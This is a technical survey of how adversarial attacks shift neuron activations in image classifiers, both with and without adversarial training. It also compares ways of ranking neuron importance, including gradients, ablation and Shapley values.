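A successful attack usually weakens the neurons that support the correct class and strengthens those that support the class the network predicts instead. Neuron sensitivity does not show this pattern because it counts rises and falls alike. Studies that tracked the direction of change found that adversarial training brings activations on attacked images much closer to those on clean images, but many neurons that count against the correct class still become too active.

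### Why an attack pushes both ways

*CIFS* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines a channel's relevance to a class as how much the class score rises when the channel's activation rises. In the layer just before the class scores, this equals the channel's weight for the class, because each score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations. A channel is positively relevant to the class if its weight is positive, and negatively relevant if its weight is zero or negative.

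Write w(c, j) for the weight of channel j for class c, and aⱼ for the channel's activation. Leaving out the constants, a wrong class t beats the correct class y when

Σⱼ [ w(t, j) − w(y, j) ] · aⱼ > 0

An attack can increase this sum by raising channels that favour t over y, or by lowering channels that favour y over t. Here is an invented example with three channels, in which an attack turns a cat into a dog:

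| Channel | Weight for cat | Weight for dog | Activation on clean image | Activation on attacked image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

On the clean image, "cat" scores 1.56 and "dog" 1.00. On the attacked image, "cat" scores 1.26 and "dog" 1.29. Most of this change comes from the fall in channel 1 and the rise in channel 2. Channel 3 is positively relevant to "cat", but raising it helps the attacker because it adds more to the "dog" score. The total activation rises only from 3.2 to 3.3, so an attack doesn't have to make a network much more active overall to change its prediction.

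Real attacks change pixels, and the layers between the pixels and the neurons limit which combinations of activations are possible. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether attacks both strengthen some neurons and weaken others.

### Vanishing snow and imaginary beds

The early evidence comes from network dissection, which labels each channel with the concept its strongest activations overlap with, such as "snow" or "bed". *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* applied it to a VGG-16 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of places. For each kind of place, the researchers identified the channels in the last convolutional layer whose removal reduced accuracy most. For ski resorts, the top four detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

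They then attacked a photograph of a ski resort so that the network would classify it as a bedroom. They used the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation that makes the network predict a chosen class. The four ski-resort channels became less active, while channels for beds, sofas and people's heads became more active in parts of the picture that contained none of these.

Across 1,000 images attacked towards various wrong classes, the channels that changed most were those most important to the original class and the target class. This result averages the absolute changes in each channel's peak activation, so it confirms which channels change but not whether their activations rise or fall. The evidence for direction comes from the ski-resort example.

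Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) named this pattern the promotion-suppression effect in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*. They found it in two targeted attacks on a ResNet-152, a much deeper network. When the attack changed the predicted label from table lamp to studio couch, lamp detectors in the deepest layer responded less and sofa detectors responded more. The attack that changed the label from airliner to seashore weakened airplane detectors and strengthened beach detectors.

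Changes in the earlier layers, which mostly detect colours and textures, depended on what the two classes had in common. The detector for orange weakened in the attack on the lamp, but the detector for blue stayed active in the attack on the airliner because both sky and sea are blue.

They also tested whether the channels that attacks disturb most tend to have a recognisable meaning. For each channel, they marked the area of the image where its activation was in its top 5%, and measured how much this area changed under an untargeted PGD attack. In most comparisons, the most disturbed channels matched human concepts better than randomly chosen channels did, at the 5% significance level. The link was stronger in deep layers. An attack evidently does more than add noise to meaningless channels, but the test again does not show whether it strengthens or weakens the meaningful ones.

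Another of their experiments indicates that suppression alone is inefficient. They tried to make the network classify a picture of a flatworm as a knot, but changed only the area that mattered most for recognising the flatworm. The largest local distortion rose to 1.2, from 0.25 in the unrestricted attack. The unrestricted attack had also altered another part of the image, where changes raised the score for "knot".

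These examples all come from targeted attacks on networks without adversarial training. A targeted attack has to raise the chosen class's score above all the others, so some promotion is expected. An untargeted attack could in principle work by suppression alone, if it lowered the correct class's score below the runner-up's.

### Larger and more evenly spread activations

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) compared standard and adversarial training by training a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 each way. They attacked the networks with 20 steps of PGD, then averaged the map of each of the 512 channels in the last layer before the class scores.

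In the standard networks, attacked images generally produced larger activations than clean ones. Adversarial training made this gap much smaller by lowering the activations on attacked images. Bai and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training limiting how much the deep layers can amplify a change in their input. This fits the finding by Roth and colleagues that adversarial training lowers a network's singular values around real images.

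They also counted how many images of a given class activate each channel of the ResNet-18. A channel counted as active if its activation exceeded a threshold, for instance 1% of the largest activation among the 512 channels. In the standard network, clean images of one class activated some channels very often and others rarely. Attacked images activated the rarely active channels much more often and the frequently active ones less often, which made the frequencies more uniform.

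Adversarial training brought the channels' activation frequencies on clean and attacked images closer together but didn't fully correct the spread. When channels were ranked by how often clean images activated them, attacked images still activated many of those between about 350th and 500th place. Bai and colleagues warn that, because the threshold depends on the network's own activations, frequencies on clean and attacked images can be compared only within the same network. The threshold is also so low that a channel can count as active while adding very little to any class score.

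Average activity across images can become more uniform even if activity within each image does not. Suppose every clean airplane image activates the same 50 channels. An untargeted attack makes the network misclassify these images as nine other classes in equal numbers, and each of those classes has its own 50 channels. Every attacked image still activates 50 channels, but the average is now spread over 450, each active in a ninth of the images.

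ReLU adds to the effect because a channel that is silent on clean images can only become active more often, while one that is nearly always active has little room to increase. Any large disturbance would tend to even out how often channels are active. Comparing attacked images with images that have enough random noise to disturb the activations equally would show how much of the pattern is specific to attacks.

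Some evidence suggests that attacks spread activation across more features within a single image. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to count the features active for each input to a ResNet-18. In the deepest of the four main blocks, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images. FGSM images activated only 1.02 times as many there, but about 1.3 times as many in the first layer. The increase in the deep layers may therefore depend on the attack taking many steps. Gonçalves and colleagues likewise found a peak in a histogram of average activation sizes in a ResNet-18 that appeared only for attacked images.

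Bai and colleagues expect a network to be more robust when its activation frequencies on attacked images are closer to those on clean images. *Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks Using Element-Wise Activation Scaling* (2022) reports a defence that may be a counterexample, because it raised accuracy under attack while making activations on clean and attacked images differ more. But the defended ResNet-18 classified 82.4% of images correctly under the Carlini-Wagner attack and only 65.8% under FGSM, which is normally a much weaker attack. This suggests that the defence obstructs the attacker's gradients, so the result is weak evidence against Bai and colleagues' view.

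### Channels that count against the correct class

Yan and colleagues ranked the 512 channels by their weight for the correct class, from most positive to most negative, because how often a channel is active doesn't show whether it helps or harms that class. They also used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 20-step PGD, and averaged the activations over all test images of a class.

In the standard network, clean images strongly and frequently activated the positively relevant channels. Attacked images amplified the negatively relevant ones, and the network classified none of these images correctly. In the adversarially trained network, clean and attacked images produced much more similar activation patterns, with strong positively relevant channels and weaker negatively relevant ones. This network classified 46.6% of attacked images correctly.

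The match was imperfect at the negative end. Around 150 channels between 350th and 512th place were still much more active on attacked images than on clean ones. For attacked airplane images, channels from about 300th place on had average activations above a tenth of the largest channel's and were active in over 40% of images.

Small rises of this kind can add up, as tiny pixel changes do at the input. If 150 channels each have a weight of −0.05 for the correct class and each channel's activation rises by 0.1, the score for that class falls by 0.75.

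Bai and Yan give similar ranges of channel numbers, but they order the channels differently. Bai and colleagues sort them by how often clean images activate each channel, and Yan and colleagues sort them by weight. The two groups of channels probably overlap, because training should keep channels that count against a class mostly inactive on images of that class, but neither ordering establishes that they are the same channels.

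A channel's negative weight for the correct class also doesn't show which other class benefits, if any. A channel that counts against "cat" may support "dog", "truck", or no particular class. To measure how much the 150 channels contribute to an error, researchers would have to multiply each channel's rise in activation by its weight for the predicted class minus its weight for the correct class.

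### Automobiles and cats

Adversarial training protects some classes much better than others. In Yan and colleagues' adversarially trained network, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 46.6% overall, but 69.0% for automobiles, 25.5% for deer and 16.7% for cats.

They attribute this to activations matching relevance better for robust classes. For automobiles, the most active channels tend to be those with the largest weights for "automobile". For cats, the most active channels rank from about 26th to 125th by weight for "cat", so the network recognises cats largely by channels that support "cat" only moderately.

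Suppose two channels have weights of 1.0 and 0.4 for the correct class and activations of 3 and 1. Together they contribute 3.4 to that class's score. If the activations swap, the total activation stays the same but the contribution drops to 2.2, so a smaller further shift in the scores is enough for another class to win.

Cause and effect are hard to separate, however, because the averages include both successful and failed attacks. The network no longer recognises most attacked cats as cats, so their activations would match the weights for "cat" poorly whatever made the class vulnerable. It still classifies most attacked automobiles correctly. Yan and colleagues did test an intervention, a defence that aligns activations with relevance, but it raised accuracy for cats only to 22.3%. Misalignment may well contribute, but correcting it this way closed little of the gap.

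Some of the accuracy gap between classes exists before any attack. Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, report accuracy by class for another adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. On clean images, its best class reached 94.4% and its worst 72.3%, a difference of 22 points. Under AutoAttack, the figures were 74.7% and 25.7%, a difference of 49 points.

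Classes that look alike may be difficult because they share channels. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) measured this sharing in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*. For each class, they multiplied each channel's activation by its weight for that class and averaged the products over attacked test images. This gives a list of each channel's contribution to recognising the class. They then computed the cosine similarity of the lists for each pair of classes, which is high if the network uses the same channels for both.

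On CIFAR-10, the positive similarities totaled 25.6 when the adversarially trained network was at its most robust, or about 0.28 per pair. Standard networks had much lower totals, but Wei and colleagues measured those on clean images, so the comparison isn't exact. Automobiles and trucks, for example, share wheels, so a wheel channel helps the network rule out birds and frogs but also raises the score for "truck" when the picture shows an automobile.

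The same may be true of cats and dogs, which would explain the mismatch that Yan and colleagues found. If a channel responds strongly to both cats and dogs, a large weight for "cat" would cause errors on dogs, so training produces a moderate one. But automobiles share features with trucks and are still robust, so shared features can't be the only factor.

The results may also depend on when in training the measurements are made. Wei and colleagues found that the sharing total fell from 25.6 to 9.0 by the end of training, while accuracy under attack fell from 47.8% to 42.5%. They argue that the network loses shared features because this further reduces its loss on the training images, even though those features help on new images. Yan and colleagues' 46.6% also comes from the end of training, after a peak of 50.6% around the 75th of 120 passes through the data. Training for too long may therefore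 explain some of the excess activity and the weakness on cats. Repeating the measurements at the peak would test this.

### When attacks succeed and when they fail

Averages over all attacked images mix two outcomes, which Kulkarni and Weng separated. They ranked neurons by their importance to each class and took the top k for every class. With A_c standing for the activations of the top neurons for class c, their measure is

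Δ_c = average over images of [ A_c(x') − A_c(x) ]

A positive value means the attack strengthened that class's neurons, and a negative one means it weakened them. The measure uses average rather than peak activations, because a few unusual images can dominate changes in the peak.

They ran 50-step PGD on five CIFAR-10 networks, four ResNet-18s and a wide ResNet. All five were adversarially trained, each with a different variant of the method. The results therefore describe how such networks fail, not how they differ from standard ones. Here are the changes as percentages of the original activation:

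| Training variant | Success: correct class | Success: predicted class | Failure: correct class | Failure: other classes | Failure: unimportant neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | −17.8 | +15.8 | −51.0 | −19.9 | −16.1 |
| NuAT | −62.7 | +56.9 | −84.8 | −6.6 | −25.1 |
| OAAT | −21.5 | +20.3 | −52.4 | −14.4 | −21.4 |
| DAJAT | −44.8 | +46.6 | −39.8 | +5.1 | −0.3 |
| TRADES-AWP | −19.8 | +23.3 | −13.4 | +13.4 | +4.5 |
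| Average | −33.3 | +32.6 | −48.3 | −4.5 | −11.7 |

"Unimportant neurons" are those outside the top k for every class. In successful attacks, these neurons and the neurons of the remaining classes changed by less than 3% in all five networks.

In every network, successful attacks weaken the correct class's neurons and strengthen the wrongly predicted class's neurons by a similar percentage. These attacks did not target a particular class, so this strengthening isn't limited to targeted attacks.

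Kulkarni and Weng report that the activations of all neurons decrease when attacks fail. This is true of the averages and of three of the five networks, but the activations of neurons for the other classes rose by 5.1% in the DAJAT network and by 13.4% in the TRADES-AWP network.

On average, the correct class's neurons weakened more when the attack failed (48.3%) than when it succeeded (33.3%), and this was also true in three of the five networks individually. Weakening these neurons a lot is evidently not enough to change the prediction. Another class's neurons must also strengthen relative to them, as the predicted class's neurons do in successful attacks.

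A failed attack may weaken nearly every neuron because PGD increases the loss, which depends on how confident the network is in the correct class, and shrinking all the scores in proportion reduces that confidence. Suppose there are only two classes, and the correct one scores 4 and the other 2, which gives the correct class a probability of 88%. If every activation halves, and the constants are zero, the scores become 2 and 1 and the probability drops to 73%. The order of the classes stays the same however far the activations shrink in this way, so the attack raises the loss but still fails. This would explain the falls in the table, though Kulkarni and Weng didn't test it.

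The table's figures for successful and failed attacks aren't quite comparable. For successes, it separates the winning class from the rest, but for failures it averages all nine wrong classes, which can hide a large increase in one of them. If one wrong class's neurons rose by 30% and those of the other eight fell by 8.8%, the average would still be about −4.5%. Failed attacks may therefore also promote one class, but not enough for it to win. Reporting the highest-scoring wrong class separately would show whether this happens.

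Yan and colleagues' results suggest that when a network misclassifies an attacked image, it often ranks the correct class second. Under 20-step PGD, their adversarially trained ResNet-18 ranked the correct class first for 46.6% of images, and first or second for 71.7%. The correct class was therefore second in almost half of the errors, so in those cases the attack had weakened the evidence for that class without erasing it.

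### Do attacks raise activations or lower them?

Bai and colleagues found that attacks raise activations, while Kulkarni and Weng found that failed attacks mostly lower them. The two findings describe different networks and different outcomes:

| Study | Training | Layer | Outcomes | Activations under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Standard | Last before class scores | Pooled | Larger and more uniform |
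| Bai and colleagues | Adversarial | Last before class scores | Pooled | Close to clean size, but rare channels still too active |
| Yan and colleagues | Standard | Last before class scores | Pooled, all successes | Negatively relevant channels amplified |
| Yan and colleagues | Adversarial | Last before class scores | Pooled, about half successes | Close to clean, except about 150 channels |
| Kulkarni and Weng | Adversarial | An intermediate layer | Successes | Shift from correct to predicted class |
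| Kulkarni and Weng | Adversarial | An intermediate layer | Failures | Lower on average |

In a standard network, PGD at the usual budget of 8/255 almost always succeeds, so the larger activations seen there come from successful attacks. In an adversarially trained network, roughly half the attacks fail. Averaging the drops in activation from failed attacks with the shifts from successful ones would show little or no overall rise, which is consistent with what Bai and colleagues found after adversarial training.

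Yan and colleagues report that adversarial training aligns attacked activations with clean ones, yet in Kulkarni and Weng's networks the correct class's neurons lose a third to a half of their activation. The discrepancy may arise because Yan and colleagues divided their averages by the largest value. Suppose three channels average 4, 2 and 1 on clean images and 2, 1 and 0.5 on attacked ones. Dividing each set by its own maximum gives 1, 0.5 and 0.25 for both, which hides the fall by half. Alignment in this sense means that the channels keep the same proportions to one another, even if their activations shrink.

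None of these studies compared successful and failed attacks on a standard network. Doing so would require a weaker attack, such as PGD at 2/255, so that some attempts fail. If failed attacks lowered activations there too, the drop would be a general feature of failed attacks, but if they raised activations, the drop would be an effect of adversarial training.

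## How can neurons be ranked by importance?

Before Kulkarni and Weng could find that attacks weaken the important neurons of a class, they had to decide which neurons are important. Researchers rank neurons in several ways, and the rankings can differ widely for the same network. The methods range from reading activations or weights directly, which takes the least computation, to testing each neuron in thousands of partly disabled networks, which takes the most.

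### Size and selectivity

The simplest ranking puts the neurons with the largest average activations first. It needs only one pass through the network per image, but it ignores what later layers do with a neuron's output.

Ranking neurons by the size of their weights takes just as little computation, but it works only in some networks. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) trained small networks with one hidden layer to recognise handwritten digits, then compared each neuron's average absolute weight with its Shapley value. The two were closely correlated when training included a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, they were almost uncorrelated in networks of up to about 50 hidden neurons, which is roughly the number the task requires.

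Neurons can also be ranked by selectivity, meaning how much more they respond to one class than to others. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) removed channels and found that selectivity poorly predicts the resulting damage. In early layers, the more selective channels even tended to matter less. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) confirmed that selectivity is a poor guide when comparing neurons across layers.

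*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) explains part of this result. Removing one channel barely lowers accuracy averaged over all classes, but it often sharply lowers accuracy on a few of them, and the channel's selectivity predicts these larger drops reasonably well. With 1,000 classes, if removing a channel lowers accuracy by 50 points on five classes, the average falls by only 0.25 points. The channel's importance therefore depends on whether the researcher measures accuracy for each class or averaged over all of them.

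### Weights and gradients

Zhang and colleagues ranked neurons in the layer just before the class scores by the votes they received across many attacked images. For each image, they calculated a neuron's contribution as its activation times its outgoing weight. The neuron with the largest contribution got 20 votes, the next one 19, and so on down to 1.

They also used the product to check whether the neurons whose activations change most under attack are also the most important. In the standard VGG-16, under targeted PGD, the rank correlation between sensitivity and importance averaged 0.43 and ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 depending on the target class. Sensitive neurons are therefore more likely to be important, but one ranking accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the other.

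Neurons in earlier layers have no direct weight to a class score. Researchers can instead measure their relevance to the class by the gradient of the score with respect to each neuron's activation. One backward pass gives this gradient for every neuron, but it describes only the effect of very small changes. Suppose a class score rises by 1 as a neuron's activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat because a later neuron that lowers the score has switched off. At an activation of 2, the gradient is zero, but removing the neuron would lower the score by 1.

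Neuron conductance, introduced in *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018), avoids this problem by adding up gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline input, such as a black image, and fades gradually into the real image. If α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image, F is the class score and aⱼ the neuron's activation, then

conductance of neuron j = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂aⱼ) · (daⱼ/dα) dα

At each small step, the method multiplies the change in the neuron's activation by the gradient at that point. In the example, the activation rises from 0 to 2, and the gradient is 1 for the first half of the rise and 0 for the second, so the conductance is 1. The conductances of all neurons in a layer add up to the difference in class score between the image and the baseline.

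The original definition tracks how much of each pixel's influence flows through the neuron, which is slow to compute. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) showed that the total over all pixels is equivalent to integrating gradients at the neuron itself, as in the formula above. The geometric reason, given in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), is that the layer's activations trace their own path as the image fades in. With 50 steps, ranking every neuron for one image takes about 50 forward and backward passes.

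The main limitations of conductance are that it depends on the choice of baseline and requires a score that has a gradient, such as a class score. Accuracy doesn't have a gradient because each prediction is either right or wrong.

### Removing one neuron at a time

Leave-one-out ablation measures importance by intervention. The researcher removes one neuron, runs the network again and records what changed. Kulkarni and Weng rank neurons for class c by

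importance of neuron j = average over images of class c of [ F_c(x) − F_c without j (x) ]

where F_c is the score for class c. The method needs a separate run over the images for each neuron. For the 512 channels of a ResNet-18's last block, this took about 28 minutes on one graphics card, with eight runs in parallel.

Their alternative took 2 minutes and doesn't remove any neurons. It builds on CLIP-Dissect, which labels neurons using CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. CLIP rates how well every training image matches each class name, such as "cat". The method then compares these ratings with each neuron's activations on the same images. A neuron ranks high for "cat" if it is active on the images that CLIP rates as most cat-like. Like any match between a neuron and a concept, the ranking doesn't show whether the network uses the neuron's output.

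To compare the rankings, Kulkarni and Weng kept only the top neurons for the class a network first predicted and silenced the rest of the layer. In two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, they kept 750 of 2,048 neurons. Clean accuracy fell by 1.3 and 1.6 points with the CLIP ranking but didn't fall with the leave-one-out ranking. Kulkarni and Weng suggest that with many classes, more neurons serve several classes at once, which the CLIP ranking captures poorly.

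On CIFAR-10, the same test can't distinguish good rankings from bad ones, because the ranking made a difference only under attack. With 50 of the 640 neurons in a wide ResNet kept, clean accuracy was 85.3% with leave-one-out, 85.1% with CLIP and 85.2% with 50 randomly chosen neurons per class.

A more basic weakness of leave-one-out is that it misses neurons that can stand in for each other. If two neurons detect the same pattern, removing either changes little, so both look unimportant. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points to this kind of redundancy to explain why experiments on selective neurons reached different conclusions when researchers removed many neurons instead of one.

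### The Shapley value

Suppose a network has two neurons, and its accuracy is 50% with both, 40% with either one alone, and 0% with neither. Leave-one-out credits each neuron with 10 points, because removing it lowers accuracy from 50% to 40%. The credits add up to 20 points, although the two neurons together produce all 50.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in the 1950s to divide the winnings of a game among its players. Applied to neurons, it averages what each neuron adds over every order in which the neurons can join. If neuron 1 joins first, it adds 40 points and neuron 2 adds 10. If neuron 2 joins first, it adds 40 and neuron 1 adds 10. Each neuron is therefore credited with 25 points, and the credits add up to 50.

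Leave-one-out can also err in the other direction. If each neuron is useless alone but both together give 50%, removing either one costs all 50 points:

| Neurons | Either one alone | Both | Leave-one-out credit, each | Shapley value, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | 40% | 50% | 10 | 25 |
| Useful only together | 0% | 50% | 50 | 25 |

*HINT* (2022) ranks neurons by their contribution to recognising a concept. It uses Shapley values because, it argues, a classifier's weights would measure this contribution correctly only if neurons worked independently of one another.

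For a network with a set N of n neurons, let V(S) be the score when only the neurons in S are working. The Shapley value of neuron i is

φᵢ = (1/n) · Σ [ V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ] / C(n−1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't include neuron i, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. In other words, the formula averages the neuron's contribution over all sets of each size, then averages over sizes. With two neurons, this gives ½ · (40 + 10) = 25. An equivalent form is easier to estimate:

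φᵢ = average over all orderings of [ V(neurons before i, plus i) − V(neurons before i) ]

No other formula satisfies the following four requirements, or axioms. The credits add up to the score of the whole network, minus any score that remains when every neuron is removed. A neuron that never changes the score gets zero credit. Two neurons that are interchangeable in every combination get the same credit. If one score is the sum of two others, a neuron's credit for it is the sum of its credits for those two.

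The proof splits any score into simple parts, each of which counts only if every neuron in a certain group is present. For the overlapping pair, the parts are 40 points if neuron 1 is present, 40 if neuron 2 is present, and −30 if both are. Neurons outside a group get none of its points, and neurons inside it get equal shares because they are interchangeable. The last axiom requires adding up each neuron's shares, so neuron 1 gets 40 − 15 = 25 points.

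If V is a class score, Shapley values and simpler measures such as leave-one-out credit agree in the layer just before the class scores. Each neuron in that layer adds the same amount to V regardless of the other neurons, so both methods credit it with its weight times the change in its activation when it is removed. The methods differ when neurons interact, as they do in earlier layers or when V is accuracy.

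### Making the calculation affordable

Ghorbani and Zou applied the method to Inception-v3, which has 17,216 filters before its class scores. The number of possible sets of filters has more than 5,000 digits, so they used three shortcuts to estimate the values.

The algorithm starts by sampling a random order of all the filters, then removes them from the complete network one by one in that order. After each removal, it measures accuracy on 128 randomly chosen images and attributes the drop to the removed filter. It repeats this with new orderings and averages each filter's drops to estimate its importance. The estimate gets closer to the true value as the number of orderings grows.

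Early truncation skips more than 90% of the passes. Removing about 10% of Inception-v3's filters at random is enough to ruin its accuracy, so the algorithm stops once accuracy falls below a set threshold and counts the remaining filters' contributions as zero in that ordering.

The third shortcut, a bandit rule, decides which filters need more samples. It is named after the problem of finding the best of several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", without wasting coins on bad ones. The algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for each filter and looks only for the top 100. If the filter currently in 100th place has a value of 0.4 points, a filter whose range is 0 to 0.1 can't be in the top 100, and one whose range is 0.9 to 1.2 surely is, so neither needs more samples. The algorithm keeps sampling only the filters whose range includes the 100th-largest value, and stops when none are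 left. On SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, the rule needed about an eleventh of the samples that plain sampling did, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.99.

Even so, the calculation for Inception-v3 took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. Ghorbani and Zou report a total of about 45 million forward passes. They also report 3,000 orderings, most of them cut off after fewer than 1,500 removals. That would come to only about 4.5 million accuracy measurements, and they don't explain the difference. Dixit and colleagues sampled 1,000 orderings of the 256 sub-networks, called experts, in the language model Mixtral 8x7B. Their calculation took just under nine days on one graphics card.

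The ranking is reliable mainly for the top filters. Inception-v3's 74% accuracy, divided among 17,216 filters, gives each an average credit of about 0.004 percentage points. With 3,000 samples per filter, the algorithm's error bound is at least about 0.23 points. Ghorbani and Zou note that this bound is pessimistic, and the SqueezeNet comparison supports this, but the order of two filters in the middle of the Inception-v3 ranking probably means little.

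### What the top filters do on clean images

Removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values cut Inception-v3's accuracy on clean images from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 cut it to 8%, and removing the top 30 left the network no better than guessing. Removing 20 random filters didn't change its accuracy. Ghorbani and Zou measured these effects on images they hadn't used for the ranking.

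The top 100 filters are more common in early layers, where they detect simple features such as vertical stripes or light versus dark. This makes the comparison with random filters less informative. Inception-v3's first layer has only 32 filters, and everything the network computes later depends on them, but a random draw of 20 from 17,216 will rarely include any of them. Drawing the random filters from the same layers as the top 20 would help separate the effect of the particular filters from the effect of their layer.

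When Ghorbani and Zou used accuracy on a single class as the score, the important filters were more often in deep layers. They first excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. Removing the 40 most important remaining filters made the network much worse at recognising the class but had little effect on overall accuracy. For zebras, one of these filters responded to diagonal stripes. For dumbbells, one responded to the shape of a dumbbell and another to people with visible arms, who often appear in pictures of dumbbells.

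In these tests, removing the filters ranked highest by Shapley value reduced accuracy more than removing those ranked highest by filter size, activation size, leave-one-out or conductance. With conductance, it took about twice as many removals as with Shapley values to reduce Inception-v3 to random guessing. For carousels, removing the top 10 filters by conductance left 64% accuracy, compared with 20% for the top 10 by Shapley value. Each class had only 25 test images, but that gap is 11 images, which is hard to attribute to chance.

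Ghorbani and Zou also report that conductance took nearly as long, at 19 hours, but they computed it separately for each filter. With the faster formula, their 100 images and 50 steps would have required about 5,000 forward and backward passes for all filters together. Conductance can therefore be computed much faster, though it is the less accurate method here.

Not every network depends on so few neurons. Dixit and colleagues removed the top 40 of 200 hidden neurons from their digit classifiers. In networks trained with a penalty on large weights, accuracy fell to chance, and the other 160 neurons turned out to be dispensable. In networks trained without one, accuracy fell only to about 50%. They measure this spread with an index based on the neurons' Shapley values cᵢ:

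D = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n, where pᵢ = cᵢ² / Σ cⱼ²

D is 1 if all neurons contribute equally, and 0.43 if 10 of 200 neurons share all the credit equally. The networks studied had only standard training, so whether adversarial training concentrates importance or spreads it out remains open. Computing D for the same architecture with standard and adversarial training would answer this.

### How far can a Shapley ranking be trusted?

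A Shapley value is calculated for a particular score, and a different score can produce a different ranking. Credits add up across scores, so a filter credited with +20 points for accuracy on zebras and −20 points for accuracy on horses gets no credit for average accuracy over the two. In the networks trained without a penalty, Dixit and colleagues found neurons like this, which helped with some digits and hurt with others. This dependence on the score is a problem only if researchers treat importance as a fixed property of a neuron. Being able to choose the score is useful for studying attacks. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022), for example, uses the change in loss under a perturbation, and Ghorbani and Zou also ranked filters by their contribution to an attack's success.

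The ranking also depends on what "removing" a neuron means. Dixit and colleagues set its activation to zero, while Ghorbani and Zou fix it at its average. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 for every image. It carries no information, so fixing it at its average changes nothing. But setting it to zero removes a constant that later layers rely on, which could ruin the network and make the neuron look vital. The average is the better choice for measuring information. Under attack, though, the result is harder to interpret, because fixing a neuron at its average on clean images both removes its information and undoes part of the shift the attack caused in its activation.

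Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, raise the deeper objection that calculating a Shapley value often means running a model on combinations that never occur in real data. They write about input features, but most of their arguments also apply to neurons. If one input is always the product of two others, for instance, changing it alone creates an impossible case, and the model's output there is little guide to how it handles real ones. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which a deliberately discriminatory model appeared fair because it behaved differently on such artificial inputs.

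A network without half its filters is artificial in the same way, since its later layers receive patterns that never occurred in training. This has a limited effect on Ghorbani and Zou's ranking because Inception-v3 stops working once about a tenth of its filters are removed. A filter therefore gets almost all its credit from orderings in which it is among the first tenth removed. The ranking mostly reflects networks that keep at least 90% of their filters, though these can still lack up to 1,700.

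Ghorbani and Zou also trained a SqueezeNet with dropout, which switches off random filters during training so that the network learns to work without some of them. This network withstood removals better, and almost half its filters were dispensable. But removing the 30 most important filters still destroyed its performance, so the dependence on a few filters isn't just a result of testing networks without filters they always had during training.

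Redundant neurons distort the ranking in a way that is harder to fix. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of one input changes the credit of every input, even though the model behaves the same. If neuron 3 joins the earlier overlapping pair as a copy of neuron 2, and adds nothing when neuron 2 is present, neuron 1's value falls from 25 to 20 and neurons 2 and 3 get 15 each. Neuron 1 now ranks first, although neurons 2 and 3 together get 30 points for the pattern they both detect. When a network spreads a pattern over many similar channels, each channel can therefore look minor.

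Single scores can't distinguish neurons that overlap from neurons that are useful only together. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose analysing pairs of neurons. A simple measure is V(both) − V(first alone) − V(second alone) + V(neither). It is −30 for the overlapping pair and +50 for the pair that is useful only together, although all four neurons have a Shapley value of 25. Inception-v3's filters form about 148 million pairs, so this analysis is practical only for a shortlist.

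Kumar and colleagues also question the axiom that credits must add up across scores. It makes the formula unique, but it has little intuitive justification when a model's parts interact. If a model multiplies two independent inputs that each average zero, both get the same credit, even if one is 10 and the other 0.1. This is less strange for ablation, because replacing either input with its average makes the product zero, so the model depends equally on both.

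Three papers from 2023 reject Shapley values for explaining predictions. An input counts as relevant here if it appears in at least one rule that guarantees the prediction and has no unnecessary conditions. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives cases where a relevant input gets a value of zero while an irrelevant one gets a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that the Shapley formula goes wrong because it includes sets of inputs that shouldn't count.

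These proofs concern which inputs logically determine one prediction. Neuron rankings concern how much performance depends on a part of the network, which researchers can test by removing that part. The removal tests on Inception-v3 are good evidence that its top filters matter for clean accuracy. They don't show that the values assigned to filters are the right size, or that a filter with a low value is unimportant.

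### Ranking in a single backward pass

Researchers repairing a network can rarely spend days on sampling, so Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, use Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values in one backward pass. Deep SHAP compares the network's activations with reference activations from ordinary inputs and treats each nonlinear step, such as ReLU, as a straight line between the two. Sun, Chen and colleagues calculate Shapley values among the neurons of a single layer, so unlike Ghorbani and Zou's method, theirs doesn't test combinations of neurons from different layers.

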